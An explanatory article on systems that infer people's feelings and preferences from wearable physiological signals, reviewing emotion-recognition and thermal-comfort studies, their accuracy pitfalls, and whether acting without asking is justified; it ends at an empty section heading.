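# Acting on preferences inferred from physiological signals instead of asking the user

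## What it means to act on a preference the user has not stated

Some computer systems estimate what a person wants from behaviour or physiological signals, and then act on the estimate without waiting for a request. Physiological signals are measurements of the body, such as pulse, skin conductance, pupil width or the electrical activity of the brain. The estimate is an inferred preference, which the person has not confirmed. Much of the work comes from affective computing, the field that builds systems to detect, interpret or respond to human emotion. The dispute about such systems is partly technical, because the estimates can be wrong, and partly about whether a system has the authority to act without asking even when its estimate is correct.

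Two actions based on the same physiological evidence can differ in who sees the result and how hard it is to undo. For example, a smartwatch assistant with access to its wearer's home lighting and calendar might detect a faster pulse and a rise in skin conductance, and classify the wearer as stressed. If it dims the living-room lights, nobody else notices, and the wearer can reverse the change at the switch. If it cancels the wearer's meeting that night, colleagues get a notice and make other plans, and restoring the calendar entry does not bring them back.

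### From signal to action

Several steps lie between the pulse and the cancelled meeting, and an error can enter at any of them:

1. Signal: the watch records the pulse and the skin conductance.
2. Inferred state: software classifies the pattern as stress.
3. Inferred preference: software estimates that the wearer would like dimmer light, or a free evening.
4. Decision: the system selects a response, which may be to do nothing.
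5. Action: the lights go down, or the cancellation goes out.
6. Feedback: the watch measures again, or the wearer turns the lights back up, and the system adjusts.

Engineers call a system closed-loop if it completes the last step and then starts over. *Seamless Human–Computer Interaction Enabled by Wearable Biointerfaces and Intelligent Systems* (Wei, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in wearable devices as sensing, algorithmic decision, feedback from the device and a renewed human response. This description does not include the preference as a separate step. The omission matters little for one of the paper's examples, a powered leg brace that responds to electrical activity in the muscles, because the muscle is already doing what the wearer wants. But a stressed wearer has not begun to cancel anything, so the system's designers are adding the inference from "stressed" to "wants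 the evening free", and that inference needs its own justification.

### What the sensors measure

Most watches measure the pulse by shining light into the skin and recording how the reflection changes as blood volume rises and falls with each beat, a method called photoplethysmography. An electrocardiogram instead records the heart's electrical activity, often through a chest strap. Either method yields the intervals between beats, and the variation in those intervals is heart rate variability. In *Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution*, a doctoral thesis on wearable emotion sensing, Al Ghoul (2026) links variation in the band from 0.15 to 0.4 cycles per second to the parasympathetic nervous system, which is active when people relax. Al Ghoul also warns that the optical method is sensitive to movement and to how well the sensor sits on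 the skin.

Skin conductance, the ease with which a small current crosses the skin, rises with sweat. In the retrospective article *Affective Computing*, Picard (2010), the engineer who named the field, calls it a sensitive measure of activation in the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for effort. Pupils widen with arousal and mental effort, but also in the dark, so an assistant that dimmed the lights and then checked the wearer's pupils would partly be measuring the effect of its own action. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp, and analysts divide the recording by frequency into bands such as theta, alpha and beta. Al Ghoul ranks EEG as the most accurate physiological signal for emotion, but it requires a headset that few people would wear all day.

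To infer a feeling from such readings, many researchers use two dimensions. Arousal is how activated a person is, from calm to excited, and valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the experience feels. High arousal is typical of excitement when valence is high and of anxiety or anger when valence is low. Skin conductance tracks arousal but reveals much less about valence, so the smartwatch could register the same rise in a wearer who dreads tonight's meeting and in one who is looking forward to it. The cause may not be emotional. Picard pointed out in *Affective Computing*, the 1995 technical report that named the field, that exercise also raises heart rate.

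Clicks, gaze and dwell time (how long someone stays on an item) have long served as substitutes for explicit ratings. Barral (2018), in *Implicit Interaction with Textual Information using Physiological Signals*, gives the example of YouTube, which bases recommendations on watching time as well as on likes. Such data are plentiful and require no effort from the user, but a video can play to someone who is paying no attention to it. A click at least shows which item the person chose, whereas a racing pulse doesn't show what caused it. Researchers can link a physiological response to its cause by controlling what a person sees and when. In one experiment that Barral reports, a model used brain signals alone to predict which terms readers judged relevant, and it did significantly better than a random baseline. A watch that records someone's pulse during an ordinary day offers no such control.

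People also have less control over bodily responses such as sweating than over behaviour such as clicking. Al Ghoul counts this as an advantage, since physiological signals are harder to mask for social reasons than a face or a voice. But it also makes it hard for people to keep a reaction private when they want to. An eye-tracking camera can record both where the eyes point, which people largely control, and how wide the pupils are, which they do not.

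### Silence, suggestion, question, action

A system that has made an inference can stay silent, storing or discarding the reading and changing nothing. It can also suggest an option and leave the person to act on it. In ICT&health's *Wearables offer early warning of depression relapse*, Benicio Frey, a psychiatrist at McMaster University, describes a future watch that warns its wearer of a likely depressive episode within four weeks and suggests visiting a health-care provider. A system can also ask, as when an assistant displays "Cancel tonight's meeting?" and waits for an answer, or it can act without asking.

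Suggestions and questions look alike on a small screen, but they differ in what happens when the wearer doesn't reply. Ignoring a suggestion changes nothing, while a question holds up a decision, so designers have to decide what happens if no answer comes. If the assistant cancels a meeting unless the wearer objects within ten minutes, it is acting after a delay, whatever the wording on the screen.

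It also matters what the person has already said. Often they have said nothing, as when the wearer never mentioned the lights and the system fills a gap. But if the wearer has told the assistant "I'm fine, keep the meeting" and the watch still detects stress, cancelling the meeting would override them. A pulse can be evidence against "I'm fine", but it is hard to see how it could be evidence against "keep the meeting", because people often keep stressful appointments on purpose.

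An episode in Picard's 2010 article shows how easily a measurement can take the place of what a person says. Jodie, a young autistic woman, learned that an event where she was due to speak would start half an hour late, and she began to pace. A friend told her that pacing was not helping. She thought it was, but she was not certain, so she took his advice and then made repetitive hand or body movements of the kind common in autism. A wristband recorded that her skin conductance went down while she paced and up during the movements that followed. When the friend saw the graph, he said he would not tell her to stop pacing again.

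Picard concludes that objective information about emotion carries much more power than self-report, or what people say about their own state when asked. This was plainly true of Jodie's friend, who kept overruling her about the pacing until sensor data supported her. But Jodie had been correct, as far as one evening's data can show. If the data had contradicted her, the friend would have had a reason to keep overruling her, even if she wanted to pace.

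### Two origins in the 1990s

Closed-loop systems of this kind go back at least to a NASA experiment on automated flight decks. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, let an operator's EEG determine whether a task ran manually or automatically. The worry behind the work was that people who only monitor an automated system lose track of the situation and react badly when it changes. Pope and colleagues compared several formulas for engagement, and the one that worked best divided the power in the beta band by the sum of the other two:

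engagement = beta / (alpha + theta)

*Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance* (Freeman, 1995), a follow-up report for NASA, explains the loop and repeats the experiment with 36 students, since the original had only six subjects. The students did a tracking task with a joystick while a computer updated the index from four electrodes every two seconds. Under negative feedback, the student took over the task when the index fell and the machine took over when it rose, which kept engagement from drifting far. Positive feedback reversed this rule. With the beta formula above, negative feedback produced more switches, as a stabilising loop should. Tracking error was also about 8 percent lower under negative feedback (11.07 against 12.03), although technical problems left performance data for only 18 of the students. Freeman calls the effect small, and the task was simple.

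This loop took control from people and returned it without asking them, but it did not infer their preferences. The index represented engagement, and the loop switched control to serve a goal the experimenters had set, without any estimate of whether the student wanted to steer.

Preferences entered this field with Picard's 1995 report, in which she treats emotion as evidence about what someone wants next. She imagines a computer piano teacher that monitors both the pupil's emotional state and the playing. A pupil who is pleased and doing well gets harder exercises. A frustrated pupil who makes many mistakes gets a slower pace and some encouragement. If the pupil seems distressed but plays without errors, the piece may be a moving requiem, a key may be stuck, or the teacher may need to ask for more information. Picard also discusses software agents that learn what news a user likes, and argues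 that the user's tolerance for more of it depends on mood.

Picard's *Affective Computing* (1997), the book that set out the field, defines affective computing as "computing that relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". This covers much more than reading people's emotions in order to act for them. Picard's own programme included self-report from the start. Picard's *Toward computers that recognize and respond to user emotion* treats it as one of two main ways to sense emotion, alongside observed expression. In *Affective Computing for HCI*, Picard (1999) accepts that some machines are useful as rigid tools and may stay that way.

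### UbiMyTherapist

UbiMyTherapist ("You Be My Therapist"), a University of Ottawa system described in Al Ghoul's thesis, shows the idea's progress and limits as of 2026. Its design combines readings from a watch, phone or earbuds with the user's medical history and a library of psychological texts. A large language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, uses this information to write a reply in the manner of a therapist. In reactive mode, the user starts the conversation. In proactive mode, the system is meant to detect distress from physiological signals and respond unprompted, for example with a spoken breathing exercise for someone who is driving or guided meditation for someone at home. On the scale from silence to action, these responses are mostly suggestions, since the user still has to carry them out.

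The prototype Al Ghoul tested had only the reactive mode. Twenty-four participants each played a fictional person (a student before exams, someone grieving for a friend, or a patient with borderline personality disorder) and typed messages to four versions of the system. The emotional histories were simulated to fit the scripts because live readings from people playing a part would have been meaningless. On a five-point scale for therapy-style conversation, participants rated the full prototype 4.50 on average, a version with the psychological texts but no personal data 3.92, and plain GPT-4o 1.25.

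These ratings are good evidence that people like replies with more context, but weak evidence for sensing. The full prototype added the medical history and the emotional record together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects, and none of the conversations used sensor readings. Five mental health professionals who rated a sample of transcripts saw a smaller gap, with 4.02 for the full prototype and 3.82 for GPT-4o with only a careful prompt. Some of them thought wearable data could reveal triggers between sessions, while others expected clients to feel measured, or worried that noisy readings would distract from what the client wanted to discuss.

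The part of UbiMyTherapist that would act on an unstated preference was still a design when Al Ghoul tested the prototype. Public accounts suggest that the system was further along. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa researchers build mental health assistant powered by AI* presents acting proactively as the system's distinguishing feature, and only near the end lists live interventions triggered by smartwatch signals among the team's plans. Popa (2026), in *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds*, likewise describes a system that offers support before the user asks.

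### Why infer at all

The usual argument for inferring preferences is that questions interrupt the user. An assistant that asked about every change in the lighting would soon be more annoying than bad lighting. Barral notes that users have proved unwilling to break off a task to give feedback, which is why search engines and video sites turned to indirect measures. Wei and colleagues write that touch and button controls on wearables occupy the hands and disrupt whatever the person is doing, while voice commands fail in noise and can reveal private information.

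Some people also cannot give a useful answer. Picard points to alexithymia, a difficulty in reading one's own feelings, and says many people lack an accurate sense of what they feel. According to ICT&health, people with depression often report symptoms only after a relapse has begun. The McMaster researchers looked for earlier signs in data from wrist-worn devices. HealthDay's *Smartwatches may soon predict a depression relapse* reports that a shrinking difference between daytime movement and night-time rest often preceded a relapse.

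Both arguments are sound but limited. Alexithymia and late-emerging symptoms justify measuring a person's state, because the person cannot report it reliably, but they do not by themselves justify acting on it without asking. Someone who cannot tell how stressed they are can usually still say whether they want tonight's meeting cancelled. The argument from interruption does apply to the decision itself, but it is much stronger for the lights than for the meeting, because a question about the lights might well bother the wearer more than a wrong guess.

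## How accurately body signals reveal how a person feels

How often an assistant misjudges a wearer's preferences depends first on how well its software can tell what state the wearer is in. Published accuracy figures range from 99 percent down to random guessing, and much of that range comes from how researchers set up their tests. The high figures come mostly from laboratories, where an experimenter controls what happens to people and when. Results have usually been far worse in ordinary life, on people whose data the software was not trained on.

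### From recording to label

Emotion recognition software first cuts a recording into windows. Their length matters because a short window can miss a slow reaction and a long one can mix several moods. *Take it Personally* (Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski, 2026), a study of smartwatch data from daily life, used ten-second windows. *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that ran 16 model designs on 19 existing datasets, used windows that covered a whole task for laboratory data and could last an hour or more for everyday recordings.

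Researchers then clean the recordings. Filters remove electrical hum and slow drift, and detection programs look for artifacts, the distortions caused by a moving arm or a loose sensor. Artifacts are hard to count. The detector that Singh and colleagues used flagged all the pulse data in four of the 19 datasets, including one recorded with clinical equipment during a memory task. Models still scored well on that dataset, so the detector was probably flagging usable data. Many teams also rescale each person's readings to that person's own range, but a new watch cannot do this on the first day because it has no record of its wearer's range.

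The software then reduces each window to a list of numbers, called features. Singh and colleagues calculated 15 features of skin conductance, such as the number and height of its peaks, and about three dozen features of the pulse, mostly measures of heart rate variability. The alternative is an encoder, a neural network that learns to compute its own features from the raw signal. An encoder can learn from recordings without labels, which are much easier to collect. Kunc and colleagues trained theirs to predict the later part of a window from the earlier part, and to match two slightly distorted copies of the same window. In the benchmark, models that used hand-designed features got 107 of the 114 top scores.

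Every window used for training or testing also needs a label. The label can come from the task or film clip (a stimulus label), from the participant's self-report, or from trained observers. In WESAD, a dataset of 15 people, the label "stress" covers the time each person spent on a standard laboratory stress test, regardless of how they felt. The last stage is a classifier that learns to match the numbers to labels. Classifiers range from simple statistical formulas to large neural networks, and no single type performed best on all the datasets.

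### What the scores measure

Most of these studies report F1, a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the smartwatch assistant judges its wearer on 100 evenings, 20 of them stressful. It flags 30 evenings as stressful and is correct about 15. Precision, the share of flagged evenings that really were stressful, is 15/30, or 0.50. Recall, the share of stressful evenings that it flagged, is 15/20, or 0.75. F1 combines them:

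F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here the result is 0.60. Flagging every evening would raise recall to 1 but cut precision to 0.20, and F1 would fall to 0.33.

F1 can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. If 90 percent of windows are "negative", a program that labels every window "negative" gets an F1 of 0.95 for that label and 0 for "positive". The plain average, called macro F1, is 0.47. The average weighted by how common each label is comes to 0.85, even though the program never detects a "positive" window. A reported F1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which average was used and what guessing would have scored.

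Accuracy also depends on whose data the test used. Windows, or short segments, from one recording resemble each other because they share a resting heart rate, a sensor position and a room temperature. If researchers split the windows at random into training and test data, similar windows from the same recording end up in both, and a model can score well by recognizing the recording. Testing on people whose data wasn't used in training prevents this. Researchers typically train the model on all participants but one, test it on that person, and repeat this for each participant. The result indicates how accurate the model would be for a new user. The same test makes sense for systems that try to infer liking or agreement.

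In *Emotion Recognition with Minimal Wearable Sensing*, Irfan, Nawaz and colleagues (2025) used software to sort ten-second segments of electrocardiograms into positive and negative emotions. The recordings came from experiments that had provoked emotions such as amusement, gratitude, anger or disgust. The software was 95.59 percent accurate when the same people appeared in the training and test data, and 69.92 percent accurate on unseen people. Irfan and colleagues credit the difference to personalization. But for the higher figure, they trained the software on three quarters of each recording and tested it on the rest. Because each recording covered one person in one emotion, the software could have sorted segments correctly by matching them to their recordings.

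### Nineteen datasets in one benchmark

Singh and colleagues used only skin conductance and the optical pulse signal, which many wearables can measure. For every dataset, they trained models to classify arousal as high or low and valence as positive or negative, then tested them on people not in the training data. Within single datasets, F1 averaged between 0.64 and 0.68, depending on the signal and the classification task. The best model reached 0.99 for arousal in simulated job interviews that two psychologists had annotated frame by frame. For people rating their feelings with a joystick while watching videos, the best model using the pulse alone reached 0.30. These scores come from the best of 16 model designs, selected by their test results, so anyone choosing a model in advance should expect somewhat lower scores.

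The benchmark's main results come from training models on one group of datasets and testing them on another. Models trained on data from daily life scored up to 0.79 on laboratory data. Models trained on expert labels scored up to 0.72 on stimulus labels and 0.76 on self-reports. Models trained on data from laboratory sensors scored up to 0.73 on a common research wristband and 0.81 on a custom-made one. These scores suggest some pattern in the signals carries over between devices and groups of people, which would help anyone pooling small datasets, but they are much weaker evidence that software can recognize a stranger's feelings.

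The F1 score of 0.81 for valence is hard to interpret. It comes from a single dataset in which about 90 percent of the segments have the same valence label. Singh and colleagues do not say which kind of F1 they used, and they give no score for random guessing. A program that always predicted the common label would score 0.85 on weighted F1, which is better than their model, but far below 0.81 on macro F1.

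The meaning of the labels is also a problem. To fit all 19 datasets into the same two categories, Singh and colleagues had to assign many labels themselves. In one dataset, they labelled running and jumping as negative valence. In another, they labelled steady cycling up to 85 revolutions per minute as positive and faster cycling as negative. A model that predicts these labels correctly may be detecting effort. For a group of people with alcohol use disorder, they classed anxiety as high arousal but stress as low arousal, partly to balance the numbers. In several other datasets, rest is labelled low-arousal and positive, while a hard task is labelled high-arousal and negative, so a model can score well on valence by detecting arousal alone. This may partly explain why five of the six headline scores are for valence, even though skin conductance is known to reveal more about arousal than about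 valence.

The models often did worse on datasets of the same kind as their training data than on datasets of a different kind. Models trained on daily-life datasets reached at most 0.49 on another daily-life dataset, compared with 0.79 on laboratory data. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the variability of daily life. But they also tried fewer models within groups of similar datasets than across groups, and the mix of labels differed between groups. Both may have contributed to the higher scores.

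### Near-perfect laboratory results

Hagos, Aryal and Burge (2026), in *From Stress to Affect*, reported much higher scores on people who were not in the training data. Their best model distinguished rest, stress and amusement in WESAD with 99 percent accuracy. On EmoWear, a dataset of 48 people who watched video clips and rated their own feelings, they reached about 92 percent for arousal and 90 percent for valence. Singh and colleagues' best F1 scores in their benchmark on EmoWear were 0.67 and 0.78. Hagos and colleagues used more signals, including breathing, movement and an electrocardiogram from a chest sensor, and neural networks that track changes over time.

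Their results show that models can tell laboratory conditions apart almost perfectly in people they were not trained on. It is less clear that the models recognized feelings. In WESAD, each label matches a task, and Hagos and colleagues accept that cues from the condition or the activity may have contributed to the results. In EmoWear, the model was tested on new participants but with the same clips used in training, so it could have learned how people typically react to a particular clip. The paper also gives two different accuracies, 91 and 98 percent, for the same type of model on WESAD's wrist data.

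Much research depends on WESAD, a dataset from 12 men and three women. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* (Sathyanarayana, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of stress detection in students. Eighty-four used existing datasets, and about 80 percent of those, or about half of all the studies reviewed, used WESAD.

### Twenty-four people in daily life

Kunc and colleagues avoided stimulus labels by asking people about their feelings during ordinary days. Forty-eight people wore Samsung smartwatches in a four-week study. The researchers trained their encoder on 2.2 million unlabelled pulse windows from 22 participants, then used data from two others for validation and from the remaining 24 for testing. An app asked these 24 people whether they had felt an intense emotion a stated number of minutes earlier. They labelled 3,066 moments, 1,475 as intense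 and 1,591 as not intense. The researchers asked about intensity because they doubted that named emotions mean the same thing to everyone.

The researchers first checked that the encoder had learned something useful. Eleven people each did seven activities, such as sitting still, breathing to a set rhythm, raising an arm and moving on a treadmill at three speeds. The researchers also used movement data to label moments from daily life as active or still. The table gives the pretrained encoder's best macro F1 scores in the activity rows and the range across all versions of the model in the emotion rows.

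| What the model had to recognize | Training data | Model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seated activity or treadmill | Other people | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Which of seven activities | Other people | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Active or still in daily life | Other people | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Intense emotion | Other people | 0.45–0.48 | 0.46 |
| Intense emotion, later days | Other people, earlier days | 0.42–0.44 | 0.49 |
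| Intense emotion, later days | Other people and the person's own earlier days | 0.44–0.47 | 0.49 |
| Intense emotion, later days | The person's own earlier days only | 0.53–0.54 | 0.49 |

The encoder could use a stranger's pulse alone to make a good guess about what they were doing, but not about whether they had just felt something intense. For intense feelings, only training on the person's own data beat random guessing. The gain was statistically significant but small, and it varied a lot from person to person. An encoder with no pretraining did equally well, so the 2.2 million windows from other people added nothing here. Kunc and colleagues trained on each person's first days and tested on later ones, so neighbouring windows could not inflate the result. Their 0.54 is therefore a fairer estimate of what personalization achieves than the 96 percent that Irfan and colleagues reported.

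Some of the study's limits probably made the task harder. It used one dataset, one signal and ten-second windows centred on a moment that people had to recall afterwards. An earlier emotion detector had triggered many of the questions when a wearer's physiology suggested an intense emotion. Some of the "no" answers therefore come from moments when the wearer's body showed signs of emotion that the wearer did not feel, which are harder to classify than randomly chosen moments. But prompting people this way had collected over 37 percent more reports of emotion than random prompting, so the detector must have picked up some useful information. Other sensors or longer windows might work better.

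### A commercial stress score against self-reports

Watch manufacturers already sell inferences about how the wearer feels, such as a stress score. *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) compared one such score with students' own reports of stress. The comparison included 730 students in the Netherlands, who wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4 for 85 days and answered four short surveys a day. Every three minutes, the watch produced a score from 0 to 100, using a proprietary formula based on heart rate, heart rate variability and activity. The researchers averaged the scores over the half hour around each survey and compared the result with the student's answer to "I feel stressed right now", on a scale from 1 to 7.

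For each extra point of reported stress, the watch score rose by 0.49 points on average. If a student went from no stress to the maximum, the score would rise by about three points out of 100, while the statistical model's typical error was about 22 points. The standardized association was 0.026, where 0 means no relationship. The association also varied between students. If it follows a bell curve across students, as the model assumes, then for roughly a third of them the score tended to fall when they felt more stressed. The results changed little when the watch score was averaged over periods from 15 minutes to four hours, whether before, around or after the survey.

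The same watch did better on sleep and tiredness. Its measure of sleep duration was robustly related to how well students said they had slept, and its "body battery" score was weakly related to tiredness. The problem therefore lies more with inferring stress than with wearables in general.

Gizmodo's *New study finds smartwatches aren’t that good at measuring stress* quotes Eiko Fried, one of the researchers, calling the stress correlation "basically zero". It also quotes advice on Garmin's website to wear the watch as much as possible, especially during sleep, to get better readings, but this is general advice to customers and does not answer the study. In an earlier article, Garmin (2025) quoted a researcher who considers one of its watches a good alternative to research-grade devices for measuring heart rate variability. Both findings can be true because a watch can measure heartbeats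 well even if its software infers stress badly.

The study's findings may not generalize far. O'Donnell (2025) notes that it used a single model from about 2018, which Garmin has since replaced. The students also reported little stress, averaging 2.43 out of 7, and the researchers had excluded people with moderate or severe depression. With few very stressful moments in the data, even a good stress score would have correlated less strongly with the students' reports.

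In a later laboratory study, *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues (2025) tested the same watch on 60 people who alternated between rest and mentally stressful tasks. Garmin's stress score differed clearly between the two conditions, but it added only marginally to predictions of how stressed people said they felt. Heart rate was a better predictor.

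Measurements at night may be more informative. the5krunner's blog post *Garmin Body Battery slammed indirectly by Altini* (2025) reports that Altini, a specialist in heart rate variability, cites a study in which people who reported more stress had lower heart rate variability and a higher resting heart rate at night. This is thin evidence, and an assistant could not learn from an overnight reading how the wearer feels about a meeting the following evening.

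### Why feelings are hard to read from the body

Feelings are hard to infer from body signals partly because a faster heartbeat or a rise in skin conductance can have many causes, as Fried notes in Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you’re stressed?*. Kunc and colleagues note that a reported emotion may also be too weak to change the pulse, or that something else happening at the same time may hide its effect. Physical activity is easier to detect because it places direct demands on the heart.

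People also react differently from one another. When Singh and colleagues trained models on one gender and tested them on the other, the best arousal scores were only 0.50 to 0.56, which they describe as close to random. Scores within the same gender were about as low, so individual differences probably matter more than gender here. More data from other people may not solve this. In the smartwatch study by Kunc and colleagues, adding other people's data to the wearer's own made the results worse.

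Scores also depend on how the data were labeled. A model trained on stimulus labels learns to recognize the stimulus, and people respond to the same stimulus in different ways. In the benchmark, such models scored at most 0.63 on datasets with self-reports. When Singh and colleagues sorted WESAD's segments into four combinations of arousal and valence, the best models scored 0.99, but each combination corresponded to exactly one task: reading, meditation, the stress test or comedy clips. On EmoWear, where the labels came from what people said they felt, the best score on the same four-way problem was about 0.29.

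Self-reports can also be inaccurate, because people may misremember a moment, misjudge their own state, or use a rating scale differently over time. Kunc and colleagues imagine someone who gives the highest possible rating to finding five dollars and, years later, to winning the lottery. A low accuracy score against self-reports therefore means that the software cannot reliably predict what the person would say, but it does not prove that the sensor is wrong, since the body may be under strain that the person has not noticed.

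### Whether emotions have bodily signatures

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether each emotion has its own pattern of bodily changes. William James argued in 1884 that emotional experience follows directly from bodily changes. If so, fear, anger and sadness might each have a recognizable pattern. Kreibig (2010), in the review *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion*, found considerable support for distinct patterns, especially when researchers separate subtypes such as sadness with and without crying.

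Siegel and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, reached the opposite conclusion after pooling 202 laboratory studies. Provoking emotions changed bodily measurements on average, but the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another, and results for the same emotion varied widely. They favour a constructionist view, in which "anger" covers many different episodes that need not share a bodily pattern.

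People who believe each emotion has a bodily signature can reply that pooling studies blurs those signatures. If one experiment provokes anger with insults and another with film clips, real differences may average out when analysts treat all anger as the same. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the variation is noise around a signature or part of the emotion itself. Kunc and colleagues side with the constructionists, who hold the second view, while Singh and colleagues cite Kreibig's review as evidence that specific emotions have bodily correlates.

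This dispute matters less for smartwatches than one might expect. An emotion could have a bodily signature on average that is still too faint to identify what one person feels on one evening. Even if no signature is common to everyone, software might learn how a particular person's body tends to react in familiar situations. The small gain from personal data in the smartwatch study is compatible with either view.

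### Unequal performance across bodies

Optical pulse sensors work better on some people than others. Kunc and colleagues warn that the sensors can perform worse on darker skin, which absorbs more of the light. They excluded people with a body mass index of 30 or more because the signal was too poor. They suggest combining the optical sensor with one that does not use light, such as a skin conductance sensor, but the combination would still need to be tested on people for whom optical sensors work poorly.

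Other gaps come from who takes part in the research. The participants in the smartwatch study shared one nationality and language, and all were healthy, with no cardiovascular disease or mental health disorder. Heart conditions and the drugs that treat them change the pulse, and mental disorders can change both emotional reactions and how people report them. Kunc and colleagues say that people with such conditions should not use emotion recognition systems trained on healthy populations. The benchmark by Singh and colleagues did not account for health or culture. In the review by Sathyanarayana and colleagues, more than a quarter of the studies did not report how many men and women took part.

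The smartwatch study left out people with depression or anxiety, among others, so the error rate could be higher or lower than the published one in systems meant to support them. A developer would have to measure the rate for these users before letting the system act on its readings.

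## Why knowing a person's state does not settle what they want

Suppose the smartwatch assistant could detect fear without error, and it detects fear from the racing pulse of a wearer who is watching a horror film. The assistant could pause the film, but the wearer may have chosen it to be frightened. In *Playing With Fear* (2020), Andersen and colleagues gave heart rate monitors to 110 visitors to a haunted house and asked how frightened they had been and how much they had enjoyed it. Enjoyment was highest at a moderate level of fear, so a frightened visitor could have wanted more fear, less fear or no change.

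Inferring what a person wants is a separate step from detecting their state, and it has its own error rate. If 90 of every 100 frightened viewers want the film to continue, an assistant that detects fear perfectly and always pauses the film will be wrong for those 90. A better sensor would not reduce these errors, because they come from assuming that a frightened viewer wants the film paused.

### What a state leaves out

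Knowing a person's state doesn't tell software what caused it or what the person is doing. Software can often get this context from a calendar, a location or the television, but even good context may not reveal a person's reason for doing something. *Personal comfort models based on a 6‐month experiment* (Tartarini, Schiavon and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier project that tried to infer from office workers' use of heated chairs whether they felt cold, but some of the workers had turned on the heat to relieve back pain.

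The person's goals and the time horizon also matter. Someone who is stressed before tonight's meeting may be stressed because the outcome matters to them, in which case they would want to prepare, and cancelling would be the worst response. Cancelling might also make tonight better but next week worse, and a pulse reading only reflects tonight. A system that acts on the reading therefore ignores next week unless its designers add something to represent it.

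People also have desires they would rather not have. Someone trying to quit smoking can crave a cigarette intensely, and the craving may well be measurable. It counts as what they want only if they endorse it, meaning that on reflection they would want it to guide what happens. That is a judgement about the craving, and a stronger craving is no evidence that the person endorses it.

### Warmer, cooler or no change

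The preference for a warmer or cooler room should be the easiest to read from the body. Skin temperature responds directly to the surroundings, and adjusting the thermostat can fix the discomfort. Researchers in this field also repeatedly ask people whether they want it warmer, cooler or unchanged, so they don't have to guess what a person in a given state wants. They then train software to predict the answers from wearables and room sensors.

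Building engineers have often aimed for a "neutral" sensation, neither warm nor cool. In *Do people like to feel ‘neutral’?*, Humphreys and Hancock (2007) collected 868 comparisons of how warm people felt and how warm they wanted to feel. On 57 percent of occasions, people wanted a sensation other than neutral. (Another version of the analysis, *Do People Like to Feel ‘Neutral’?*, puts the figure at 48 percent.) Even with an exact reading of how warm someone feels, a thermostat could therefore adjust the room the wrong way, which is a good reason to ask people what they want.

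Liu, Schiavon and colleagues (2019), in *Personal thermal comfort models with wearable sensors*, had 14 people wear sensors for at least 20 hours a day over two to four weeks. The sensors measured heart rate, movement, skin temperature at the wrist and ankle, and air temperature near the body. Participants answered the question about 275 times each, and the researchers trained separate models for each person. Median accuracy was 78 percent, which sounds high. But people mostly want no change, which makes plain accuracy misleading. Liu and colleagues therefore also reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

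kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the predictions would match if the model gave its answers in the same proportions but at random. Kappa is 0 for a model that does no better than this and 1 for a perfect one. The median kappa was 0.24. A model with that kappa and 78 percent accuracy would have a chance agreement of about 71 percent, so its gain over chance would be about 7 percentage points out of a possible 29, or only about a quarter.

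Tartarini and colleagues collected much more data per person. Twenty people in Singapore answered questions on a smartwatch for 180 days. They wanted no change 58 percent of the time, although three quarters of the answers came at temperatures above 26.6°C. The personal models had a median accuracy of 0.78, reported as an equivalent F1 score, and ranged from 0.56 to 0.99 across individuals.

*Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the data from the Singapore study, with three of that study's four researchers on the team. One participant had answered "no change" 225 times out of 231. A model trained for that person was 97 percent accurate but missed all six occasions when the person wanted a change, which were the only times a thermostat would have needed to act.

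The team mainly wanted to know whether a system could predict a new user's preferences from similar people, grouped by personality questionnaires or by a few early answers. They used the Singapore data and data from 72 other people, who wore an Apple Watch and a smart ring for four weeks. The group-based models were about as accurate as always predicting the most common answer. Their macro F1, which gives rare answers the same weight as common ones, was at most 0.32, while picking one of the three answers at random would score 0.33.

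Models trained on the person's own answers did better, with a macro F1 of 0.51 in Singapore and 0.41 in the new group. So these models could predict when people want a change, but only slightly. In the new data, preference had a correlation of 0.45 with room temperature and 0.02 with heart rate, whereas Tartarini and colleagues had found heart rate among the most useful inputs. Both findings could be right if heart rate helps only in combination with other readings, for example by indicating how active someone has been.

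More data might improve these results. In the four-week study, people gave their rarest answer only about seven times on average, which is too few for a model to learn from. Even modestly accurate personal models can be better than what buildings use now. On the Singapore data, the personal models were right about three quarters of the time, compared with about half for the standard thermal comfort formula.

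*From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (Ihianle, Manu and colleagues, 2026) used the data from Liu and colleagues to train a model for each of the 14 people, then connected the models to simulated temperature controllers. The most cautious controller did nothing in about 98 percent of its decisions. Its choices matched people's recorded wishes 69 percent of the time, but its kappa was slightly below zero, so it was no better than chance at picking when to act. A bolder controller changed the temperature in more than half of its decisions. It matched the recorded wishes only 44 percent of the time, but its kappa was 0.13 because it caught more of the occasions when people wanted a change. The same models guided the controllers and determined their rewards, and nobody felt the simulated changes, so the experiment does not show whether anyone would have been more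 comfortable.

Published accuracy is often higher than in these field studies. Spanodimitriou, Ejaz and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Sensing for Personal Thermal Comfort in the Built Environment*, reviewed 117 studies and found a median accuracy of about 90 percent when models were tested on people whose data they had been trained on, and 85 percent when they were tested on new people. But 62 percent of the studies took place in laboratories, where researchers can make a room plainly too hot or too cold. Only five studies used the readings to control a building.

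### Preferences in brain recordings

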